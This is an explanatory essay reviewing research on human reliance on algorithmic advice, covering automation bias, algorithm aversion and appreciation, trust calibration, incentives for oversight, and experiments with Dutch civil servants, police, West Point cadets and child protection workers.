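The figures in this example are invented, except the software's reliability, which matches that of the aid in the flight experiment. The software is right 94% of the time, and a check catches four errors in five. A check takes the official five minutes. An uncaught error takes her 60 minutes, because the claimant complains and the file comes back to her. A check therefore saves her an average of 0.06 × 0.8 × 60, or about 2.9 minutes. That is less than the five minutes it takes, so she does better by not checking.

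The claimant would want the official to check. An average advance is roughly £570, or about 40 hours' pay at £14 an hour. If the official bore a loss of that size, a check would save her 115 minutes on average and take five. Checking would be worthwhile unless the software was wrong in fewer than one case in 384. Her decision not to check is rational for her but bad for the people whose requests she decides, and calling it a bias does not identify the problem. Training her to understand automation bias would change the calculation only if it made her better at catching errors.

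The rule also implies that better software is harder to supervise. The next table shows how large the official's own loss must be for a five-minute check to be worthwhile, assuming a check always catches four out of five errors.

| Reliability of the software | Loss needed to justify a check |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 hour |
| 94% | about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 hours 25 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 104 hours |

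Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call a version of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as errors become rarer. A rational manager may therefore delay adopting the better system, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) generalises the result. If pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's accuracy improves.

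The rule is too simple for an office, partly because it treats all errors as equally easy to catch. The crowdworkers corrected 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the reporting rules. If *d* is 0.31, the official's expected benefit falls from 2.9 minutes to 1.1, so she has the least reason to look for the errors that take the most expertise to find.

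It also leaves out the burden of acting on what she finds. If an override takes 20 minutes of paperwork, catching an error saves her only 40 minutes, and the expected benefit of a check falls to 1.9 minutes. Any blame she might receive for overriding would reduce that benefit further.

The rule also treats all recommendations as equally reliable. Suppose the official knows that the software is right only 70% of the time when several claims share an address. Checking those requests saves her more than 14 minutes each on average, so it is worth doing even though checking every request is not. According to the Wharton article, checking is also worthwhile when AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can direct their checks to the weak ones. An agency that tells officials where its model tends to fail may get more useful checking than one that orders them to check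 everything.

It is harder to say whether people reason this way. In the flight simulator, a check took only a glance, but an error had almost no consequences for the students either, so the rule could justify checking or not checking. A proper test would vary the loss from an error and see whether people's checking changed. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. But the offer was worth only about 7.5 pence to a participant with an average chance of winning it, so we can't tell whether a larger reward would have worked.

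### Reliance over time

The official also has to estimate the software's reliability from experience. Suppose she checks her first ten recommendations. If the software is wrong in 6% of cases and she catches four errors in five, she has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. She may well conclude that checking is a waste of time, and once she stops, she no longer sees the errors that might change her mind.

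*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a related problem, in which workers decide how hard to work based on how capable they think the AI is. If they misjudge its capability, improving the AI may not improve the combined results of worker and AI.

The experiments gave different results on how quickly experience changes behaviour. People with the constant routine in the 1993 study became worse at catching failures after about 20 minutes. Beck and colleagues tried to create a first impression much faster by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. The difference had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. The researchers suggest that participants may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have considered each table afresh. Three tables also give people very little experience compared with months of casework.

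How much people rely on a machine may depend on the form of its help as well as its record of accuracy. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In a later article, Spatola writes that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system then gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

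That last finding is hard to explain as a sensible response to the aid's good record. Someone who skips a laborious check because the aid is usually right should still notice a mistake that takes no effort to see. People seem instead to have formed a habit of not looking. The article gives no error rates, so it does not show how large the effect was or how long it took to develop.

People who know they rely too much on a machine may still not stop. INSEAD Knowledge's *How demand AI assistance undermines learning* describes an experiment in which students learned chess with AI help. Those who could ask for help whenever they liked learned less than half as much as those whose access the system regulated. They knew they were relying on the AI too much, but they used it more and more. A benefits official may have even less reason to resist relying on a score, because she may see no harm to herself,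 whereas the students were losing skill they wanted to gain.

A fraud score with a recommendation to refuse is close to a direct answer, especially if the official sees it before opening the file. Spatola argues that offices encourage officials to accept a system's recommendations routinely when time is scarce, managers set productivity targets and superiors endorse it. He describes reliance in these conditions as "both socially and cognitively rational", a view close to Moray's. The habit is most dangerous when fraudsters adopt a new method or the agency installs a new version of the model, because officials may continue to check as little as they did when the software was working well.

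Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure. An agency could do this by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and stopping them before they affect a claimant. The planted errors would also give the official more reason to check. If one recommendation in twenty were a planted error, about 10.7% of all the recommendations she saw would be wrong. If she also had to spend an hour retraining each time she missed a planted error, the expected benefit of a check would rise from 2.9 minutes to 5.1, just above the five minutes it takes.

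## When do people trust an algorithm more than a person, and when less?

*Algorithm aversion* means giving an algorithm less weight than equally good or worse human judgement. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving advice more weight because it is labelled as coming from an algorithm. Psychologists have found both, sometimes with almost the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use the case of the USS Vincennes to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, or overreliance on machines. In 1988 the crew of this American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

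### Trust and reliance

Trusting a machine is different from relying on it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and trust shapes whether they intend to rely on it, but circumstances affect whether they do. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on. A benefits official may distrust a score but follow it because her supervisor questions every override.

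The definition of trust refers to the trusting person's goals. An official who mainly wants to clear her queue by Friday can trust the software to help with that while doubting that its scores are accurate. If researchers surveyed her and asked only whether she trusts the software, they would miss this difference.

People's general attitudes toward automation can also wrongly predict how well they monitor it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

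*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the aid's actual reliability. An official can be well calibrated on average and still make poor decisions about particular requests. Suppose the fraud software that was right 70% of the time on shared addresses is right 97% of the time on other requests. If she trusts it equally on all requests, she will trust it too much on shared addresses and slightly too little on the rest. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call *specificity*, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or situation.

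"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" traces trust to three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the machine does, including how often it has been right. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the task. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. An official might know that her agency's fraud software has a good record, not know how it calculates a score, and suspect that the agency bought it to cut spending. Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. An official who knows only the software's record may stop trusting it after a few bad scores. If she also understands why shared addresses lead to errors, she can keep trusting it in other cases.

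### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence of aversion is in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read information from real applications and forecast each student's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

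Before the main task, some participants made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they had been. Others saw the model's results for 15 students, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better choice in all five experiments. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model on the student task, and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model beat the human, but as a group, the 741 were still among the least likely to choose it.

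In the first experiment, the average participant would have earned $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own, so choosing their own cost people only about 40 cents. The results do not show whether people would have chosen their own forecasts as often with a week's pay at stake.

Loss of confidence in the model explains part of this behaviour. In all four experiments that tested this, seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing a human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one. But people who had seen the model perform were, on average, about equally confident in the model and the human, and most of those who rated the two equally chose the human.

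Mary Dzindolet and colleagues also found in 2002 that people turned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. They proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, which makes its mistakes more noticeable and more damaging to trust. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked 6.0 correctly.

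Participants were just as unrealistic about themselves. They expected to get 16.7 states exactly right, but the human average was 2.2. Among participants who had seen both sets of results, estimates for both the model and themselves were about half as high. In another of the experiments, people who had watched the model said it had done about as well as they expected. Expectations were inflated, but disappointment with the model does not seem to be the whole explanation.

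### Advice labelled as an algorithm's

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looked like the opposite result. In its first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the true weight) and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

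Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), people averaged 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one.

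The label had a similar effect when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues invited 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to favour the human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one earlier participant's guess, and the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 earlier participants. To be as accurate as possible, people should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the single guess and almost all the way towards the algorithm's advice. They moved 24% of the way towards the single guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's advice, so they fell further short with the algorithm.

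### Why both results can be true

Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that the two sets of findings are therefore similar for people who have not yet seen an algorithm fail.

The studies also differed in the alternative to the algorithm. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose between the model's estimates and their own, while for most of Logg's the alternative was advice from someone else. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and had 403 people choose before seeing any results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people thought more highly of their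 own estimates than of a stranger's.

Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. One of Dietvorst's experiments supports this reading. When the researchers paid people for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, rather than within five, they became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, though they thought no worse of it. An official who finds most files easy may neglect an algorithm's score for the same reason.

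The human advisers in Logg's experiments were mostly ordinary members of the public, and people might trust a professional more. In a 2006 study that Logg and colleagues cite, people who imagined they were patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. The benefits official usually weighs the score against her own reading of the file, and sometimes against the opinion of an experienced colleague. She is less likely to trust the score over either of these than over an anonymous stranger's guess.

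An official who records her own view before she sees the software's score is less likely to repeat the software's mistakes, but she may stick to her view even when the score is right. If she sees the score first, she may never form her own view.

The kind of task also affects how people think about the algorithm. Dietvorst's participants rated human forecasters better than the model at treating students individually and noticing exceptions, but saw no such human advantage when the task was to rank states. Officials who decide about people's lives may also feel that every case is different. But such beliefs do not always determine what people do, since Logg's participants preferred the algorithm's advice even about romantic attraction.

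### Expertise and knowledge of AI

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 professionals in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors. The professionals and 301 members of the public made three forecasts about business and world politics and estimated the weight of the person in the photograph. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

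The professionals discounted human advice as heavily as algorithmic advice, so they were not especially averse to algorithms. Ignoring all advice also means ignoring bad advice, an advantage this experiment could hardly show. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists similarly resisted more of the wrong suggestions. Logg's experiment is a weak basis for judging experts in general because it used only three forecasts, one of them accompanied by a badly misleading probability.

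In the same experiment, people who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from both the algorithm and the person. In the first experiment, participants who were better with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice but not to the person's. We can't tell from either correlation whether the more knowledgeable people were better at recognising when an algorithm was wrong, because the experiments compared responses to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person and did not include deliberate errors.

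In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task better suited to that question. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Sweden, China and Russia, though they sampled only cities in the last two. As Kahn and colleagues describe the task, each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers could therefore look for both overreliance, which is dropping a right answer for wrong advice, and underreliance, which is keeping a wrong answer when the advice is right.

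Military cadets whose education included AI later did the same task and were better calibrated than comparable members of the public. This fits the idea that knowledge of AI improves reliance on it, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, including their training in military decisions. The result therefore doesn't show that a course on AI would improve how an agency's caseworkers rely on algorithms.

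### Cognitive surrender

Dietvorst's and Logg's participants received numbers from a simple model, whereas a chatbot answers in fluent sentences and may add reasons. In the Wharton School preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from deliberately giving a machine a limited task, such as using a calculator for a sum.

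Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting but wrong answers. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when they had made mistakes.

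If those figures held in general, a chatbot would improve accuracy overall if it answered more than three in eight questions correctly. A similar calculation for the flight experiment gives a much higher threshold of about four in five. The puzzles may explain some of the difference, because people who often fall for the tempting wrong answer have less accuracy to lose.

The results also fit a less alarming explanation than surrender. If people sensibly expect a chatbot to know more than they do, they will tend to follow its answers, and their accuracy will rise and fall with its accuracy. Shaw and Nave's better evidence of insufficient scrutiny is that people were more likely to follow the chatbot if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence. But these experiments, like the flight experiment, had no human adviser for comparison. When participants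 followed the chatbot's wrong answers, they did something close to what earlier researchers called a commission error.

The third experiment is the most relevant to algorithm aversion. Participants earned money for each correct answer and received feedback after every question, so they could discover that the chatbot had misled them. Incentives and feedback may have weakened the effect, but the faulty chatbot still reduced accuracy. This suggests that people don't always abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, since its wrong answers should otherwise soon have stopped doing harm. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers also behaved much the same whether their first three AI suggestions were all right or all wrong.

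The older evidence of overreliance therefore holds up better with language models than the evidence that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make errors. The difference may come from the choice that people faced. Dietvorst's participants had to commit to one forecaster for all ten students, while Shaw and Nave's could decide separately on each question. People may be unwilling to rely on an algorithm for a whole set of decisions but still ask it for help with the next one.

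### Officials who see mostly mistakes

Officials also decide case by case, but they don't all see the same software mistakes. Suppose the fraud software recommends refusing 1,000 requests and is wrong about 60 of them, and officials follow every recommendation. Thirty of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do 20 of the rightly refused ones. The appeals officer sees 50 cases and finds the software wrong in 30 of them. The officials who made the refusals will hear of 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases if the agency tells them the appeal results, and of none otherwise.

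The software is wrong in 6% of cases, but it appears wrong in 60% of the cases the appeals officer sees and in 3% or less of those the other officials see. The experiments suggest that the appeals officer could become too sceptical of good scores while the other officials go on accepting bad ones. If the agency tried to correct either the underuse or the overuse by telling all staff to trust the software more, or less, it would make the other problem worse.

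Officials can lose trust in an algorithm without seeing its mistakes themselves. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip shape trust before people have any direct experience. A public failure can do the same, as when reliance on algorithmic advice fell after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. An official might then distrust a well-tested model because another agency used a bad one.

Officials may be less likely to underuse an algorithm if they can override it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Participants in the 2015 experiments had to accept or reject a model wholesale. An official who can override a score has more control, so she may be more willing to use the model than they were. But she can also replace a correct recommendation with a wrong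 one.

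## Do public decision-makers defer to algorithms in experiments?

When Dutch citizens and civil servants made a simulated public decision, they did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reported three survey experiments, two with citizens in February and March 2020 and one with civil servants in February 2021. Like the benefits official, the participants saw a score alongside other evidence about the same person and could override it, which about nine in ten did. The experiments also tested whether people follow a score more often when it fits a stereotype about the person.

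### Three teachers and two permanent jobs

Participants acted as board members of a fictional secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Each participant chose whose contract not to renew. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers with no professional certificate, so ordinary citizens could face such a decision. The researchers had in mind Sarah Wysocki, a well-regarded American teacher who was fired because of an algorithmic score.

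Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer, which was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. They also saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted each teacher's future performance. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. The researchers told some participants that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores and told the others that consultants had. They gave both groups the same accuracy figure, 95%.

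The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative evaluation. In 2020 she had the best evaluation in one version of the task and the mixed one in the other. Participants therefore had to choose between the score and the evaluations, and "following the score" meant ending her contract.

This design fills a gap in the flight experiments, where no human adviser gave the same wrong directives as the machine. It also uses a narrower definition of automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted it as bias only if people followed the algorithm more often than they followed human experts. Under the flight researchers' broader definition, someone could show automation bias even if they would believe a human consultant just as readily.

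### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

The table shows how often participants followed the score. The odds ratio compares the odds of following it under the two labels. A ratio of 1 means the label made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means participants followed the score more often when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the experts | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
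|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020, citizens | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| March 2020, citizens | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| Both 2020 experiments | 1,509 | 11.1% | 10.5% | 1.07 (0.77 to 1.48) |
| February 2021, civil servants | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

The citizens treated the two labels almost identically, but the estimates are imprecise. If 10.5% of people follow the experts, the combined 2020 results are consistent with about 8% to 15% following the algorithm, and the February experiment alone is consistent with 7% to 18%. So the word "algorithm" is unlikely to double the rate at which people follow a score, but it could raise that rate by two-fifths.

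An increase of four percentage points could matter to a large agency. If wrong scores conflicted with the case file 10,000 times a year, it would mean 400 more wrong decisions. The combined 2020 experiments had about 750 people per label. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 2,600 per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10.5% to 13%.

Some of the people who chose the teacher with the lowest score may not have been following the score. In February 2020, 11.5% of those with the algorithm label chose her, but 11.2% chose the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, so some participants evidently had other reasons or paid little attention. The experiments had no group that saw no scores, so it is unclear how many people would have chosen the lowest-scoring teacher anyway.

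It is also unclear who made a mistake, because the teachers were fictional and nobody could find out which of them would have done well. Participants who believed the 95% figure, and thought less of the personnel officer's judgement, had a good reason to follow the score. The nine in ten who overrode it may have shown sound judgement or ignored good advice. They overrode the consultants just as often, so they may have found a written description of a teacher more convincing than a number.

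### Civil servants were more wary of the algorithm

For the 2021 experiment, a government-owned research programme invited 3,294 members of its panel of civil servants, and 1,345 took part. The participants worked for ministries, municipalities, provinces, water boards, the armed forces and the police. Their average age was 55, about nine years above the civil service average, and fewer than three in ten were women. This time, the teacher with the lowest score always had the best evaluation, which may be one reason why fewer people followed the score, whichever label it carried.

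The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. If 8.6% of such staff follow experts, the confidence interval implies that between 3% and 7% follow an algorithm.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the difference to timing. The survey began a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials using an algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud. A third of all participants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, which is not a significant difference.

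That last comparison is weaker support than it seems. The 498 better-informed staff were a minority of the sample, and their results point in the same direction as everyone else's. If about half of them had each label, about 3.6% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the experts. That gap is wider than their colleagues', as the researchers' explanation predicts, but by a rough calculation, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 15 times in 100. Staff who know about government algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, for instance because they work with such systems and have seen them fail.

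### When the advice fits a stereotype

*Selective adherence* means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. The idea comes from research on *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support one's existing beliefs. Earlier studies had found that politicians and officials accept performance figures that suit their beliefs and dispute those that don't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to treat algorithmic scores the same way.

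They also suspected that algorithms might make the problem worse. A decision-maker may feel less responsible when a machine seems to be making the decision, and so may be less alert to prejudice. Or the apparent neutrality of a number may give people an excuse to act on a prejudice they already have. A benefits official who distrusts claimants with foreign surnames could refuse one of them because of a score of 84, and sincerely believe she was only following the evidence.

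To test this, the March 2020 experiment varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, like those of the other two teachers. Others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The 2021 experiment did the same with civil servants as participants. Both analyses included only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants and source of the score | Followed it for a Dutch surname | Followed it for a Moroccan surname |
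|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| **Citizens, both sources** | **8.6%** | **12.3%** |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| **Civil servants, both sources** | **8.3%** | **5.0%** |

Among the citizens, 12.3% (47 of 383) followed the low score when it belonged to the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, compared with 8.6% (35 of 409) when it belonged to a Dutch teacher. The odds ratio was 1.50 (confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40), so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to more than a doubling of the odds.

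This difference is significant at the .05 level only if the test is one-sided. A two-sided test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in either direction, and gives p = .083. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, and gives p = .04. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc registered their prediction in advance, which makes the one-sided test defensible. It is harder to defend if a difference in the opposite direction would also need explaining, and the civil servants later showed such a difference.

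The evidence that citizens follow *algorithms* selectively is weaker still. With the algorithm label, the surname changed the rate by one percentage point. Nearly all of the difference came from people who thought the scores came from consultants. The researchers found that the surname's effect did not differ significantly between the two labels, and concluded that selective adherence occurs with both. But the figures are equally consistent with an effect that occurs only with human advice, and they do not support the idea that an algorithm makes the problem worse.

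The experiment also always gave El Amrani the lowest score, so participants who ignored the scores and were simply readier to fire a Moroccan-Dutch teacher would have produced the same result. To separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination, the researchers would have had to give the name El Amrani to a high-scoring teacher in some versions, or show some participants no scores. The distinction matters to an agency because changing how it presents scores might help if its staff use them selectively, but would do little good if they discriminate whatever the score.

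### Why did the pattern reverse?

The civil servants were *less* likely to follow a low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than for a Dutch one (odds ratio 0.57, two-sided p = .020). If the surname had affected both groups equally, a gap this wide between the two experiments would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand, by a rough calculation from the published intervals. Chance could still have exaggerated either result.

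Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the most plausible cause here too. It had mostly harmed families of foreign descent, so it may have made civil servants alert to discrimination just before they took the survey. Other research suggests that people can reduce their racial bias when strongly motivated. If this explanation is right, the effect may have faded as the scandal left the news.

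Social desirability, the wish to give answers that others will approve of, would produce the same figures. The survey was anonymous, but it came through a panel with links to the government, and the civil servants had just watched a government fall over discrimination. They could easily have guessed that the name of one of the three teachers, El Amrani, was there to test for prejudice. In that case their answers are weak evidence of how they would treat a real teacher or claimant when they were busy and not thinking about prejudice.

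The effect of the scandal is hard to separate from social desirability because the scandal would have strengthened that too. The Moroccan surname lowered the rate by about the same number of percentage points whether the score came from an algorithm (3.2) or from experts (3.6), which slightly favours a general caution about discrimination over a specific worry about biased algorithms. The relative drop was steeper for the algorithm, but the difference between the labels was far from significant.

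Civil servants might also be less prejudiced than other citizens because of their training. The researchers doubt this, since earlier studies have found discrimination among highly educated officials. But their experiments cannot rule it out, because the citizens answered before the height of the scandal and the civil servants after it. Testing civil servants in early 2020, or citizens in 2021, would have shown whether the occupation or the date mattered more.

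### Predicting whether defendants will reoffend

Other evidence on selective adherence comes from American experiments with *risk scores*, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another offence. In studies published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed members of the public details of real or realistic arrests and asked them to predict this risk, with or without an algorithm's assessment. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, participants relied more on the algorithm when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. Green and Chen called this pattern "disparate interactions".

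These studies have an advantage over the teacher experiment because they include a group that saw no assessment. If participants simply judged black defendants more harshly, that group would do so too. A larger racial gap among participants who saw the scores suggests that the bias lies partly in how they used the scores.

Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also in 2019, gave laypeople a similar task and found that the algorithm's prediction did not significantly change their decisions, even when the researchers told them how accurate it had been or paid them for correct answers. An agency that wanted its staff to use a good risk score might worry about neglect as much as overreliance.

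Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that neither team compared the algorithm with a human expert who gave the same number, so any effect might have come from numerical advice in general. They add that participants saw no separate evidence against the score, so the studies are a poor test of whether people follow an algorithm despite such evidence. The participants were also not judges. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of people has her own view of what predicts reoffending and might give an algorithm less weight, or might give it more because she must defend her decision in public.

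### Police officers and their own judgement

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023), by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment conducted with 124 serving Dutch police officers in May and June 2021. The officers read up to three descriptions of crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. They had to choose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A simulated AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

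The researchers had asked officers in earlier interviews which place they would normally prefer. In the robbery, for example, the suspects had fled in a fast car, and officers expect such suspects to use the motorway. A place near the motorway entrance therefore matched their professional judgement, and the other place conflicted with it. For each crime, the researchers randomly gave each officer a matching or a conflicting recommendation, with or without a one-sentence explanation.

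Officers trusted recommendations more when they matched their own views, with trust averaging about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.9 when the advice conflicted. The explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to *confirmation bias* (favouring information that supports what one already thinks) rather than automation bias. Their claim that officers trust only recommendations that confirm their views is too strong, because average trust in conflicting advice was still well above the middle of the scale.

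Putting more trust in advice that agrees with one's own judgement is not necessarily a bias either. Suppose an officer and the software each pick the better of two places 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. When they disagree, the software is right only half the time. A rational officer would therefore trust matching advice more. To demonstrate bias, researchers would have to show that officers gave conflicting advice less weight than its accuracy deserved, but this experiment had no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

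The link between trust and behaviour was also modest. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer followed the recommendation by about 28%, and the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. By that estimate, the average gap in trust between matching and conflicting advice would raise the rate of following from 50% to about 52%. The match may well have affected officers' choices more directly, but none of the study's three hypotheses compared how often they followed matching and conflicting advice. The researchers also excluded from the analysis a group that received no recommendation, whose choices could have shown where officers would have gone unaided.

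The police officers answered their survey about three months after the civil servants, in the same country, and still rated the software fairly highly. If the benefits scandal made Dutch officials wary of algorithms, that wariness may have been limited to systems that judge people, such as fraud scores, and not extended to predictions about escape routes. But the police study had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether officers would have trusted a colleague's suggestion even more.

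### Cadets identifying aircraft

A more recent experiment, reported by Kahn and colleagues, used a task with right and wrong answers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They could tell by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to check the advice, but in some of the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden.

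The cadets changed their answers less often than 702 people from the earlier international survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The summary tables give rates of 14% for the cadets and 23% for the survey group, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. On either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference (6.5% and 6.1%). The matched public sample also treated AI and human advisers much alike. These results agree with those for Dutch citizens in 2020, who had a different task and much more time.

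The cadets may have been better calibrated because they were better at identifying aircraft, rather than because of their education in AI. In the practice rounds, without advice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer when advice contradicts it. If skill at the task explains the difference, an agency would gain more by training its officials in the task itself, such as recognising fraud, than by teaching them about AI.

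In the easier rounds, the public sample made commission errors, meaning they followed wrong AI advice, in 9% of trials. The advice was wrong in only about half of trials, so people followed more than 9% of the wrong advice. The cadets, who are future army officers, volunteered for an online survey of about twelve minutes in return for a small amount of course credit. Neither they nor the public sample had ever made such a decision in real life.

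### Social workers with a risk score

The experiment closest to the benefits office took place in a working agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with child protection workers in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. About 170 workers took part, in teams of around five. Each morning the teams read new reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could consult an algorithm's score for each child. The trial covered 4,681 children.

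The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. It was informative but often wrong about individuals. Given one random child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the score would rank the removed child higher about 76% of the time. Even among children with the top score of 20, the predicted chance of removal was only 48%.

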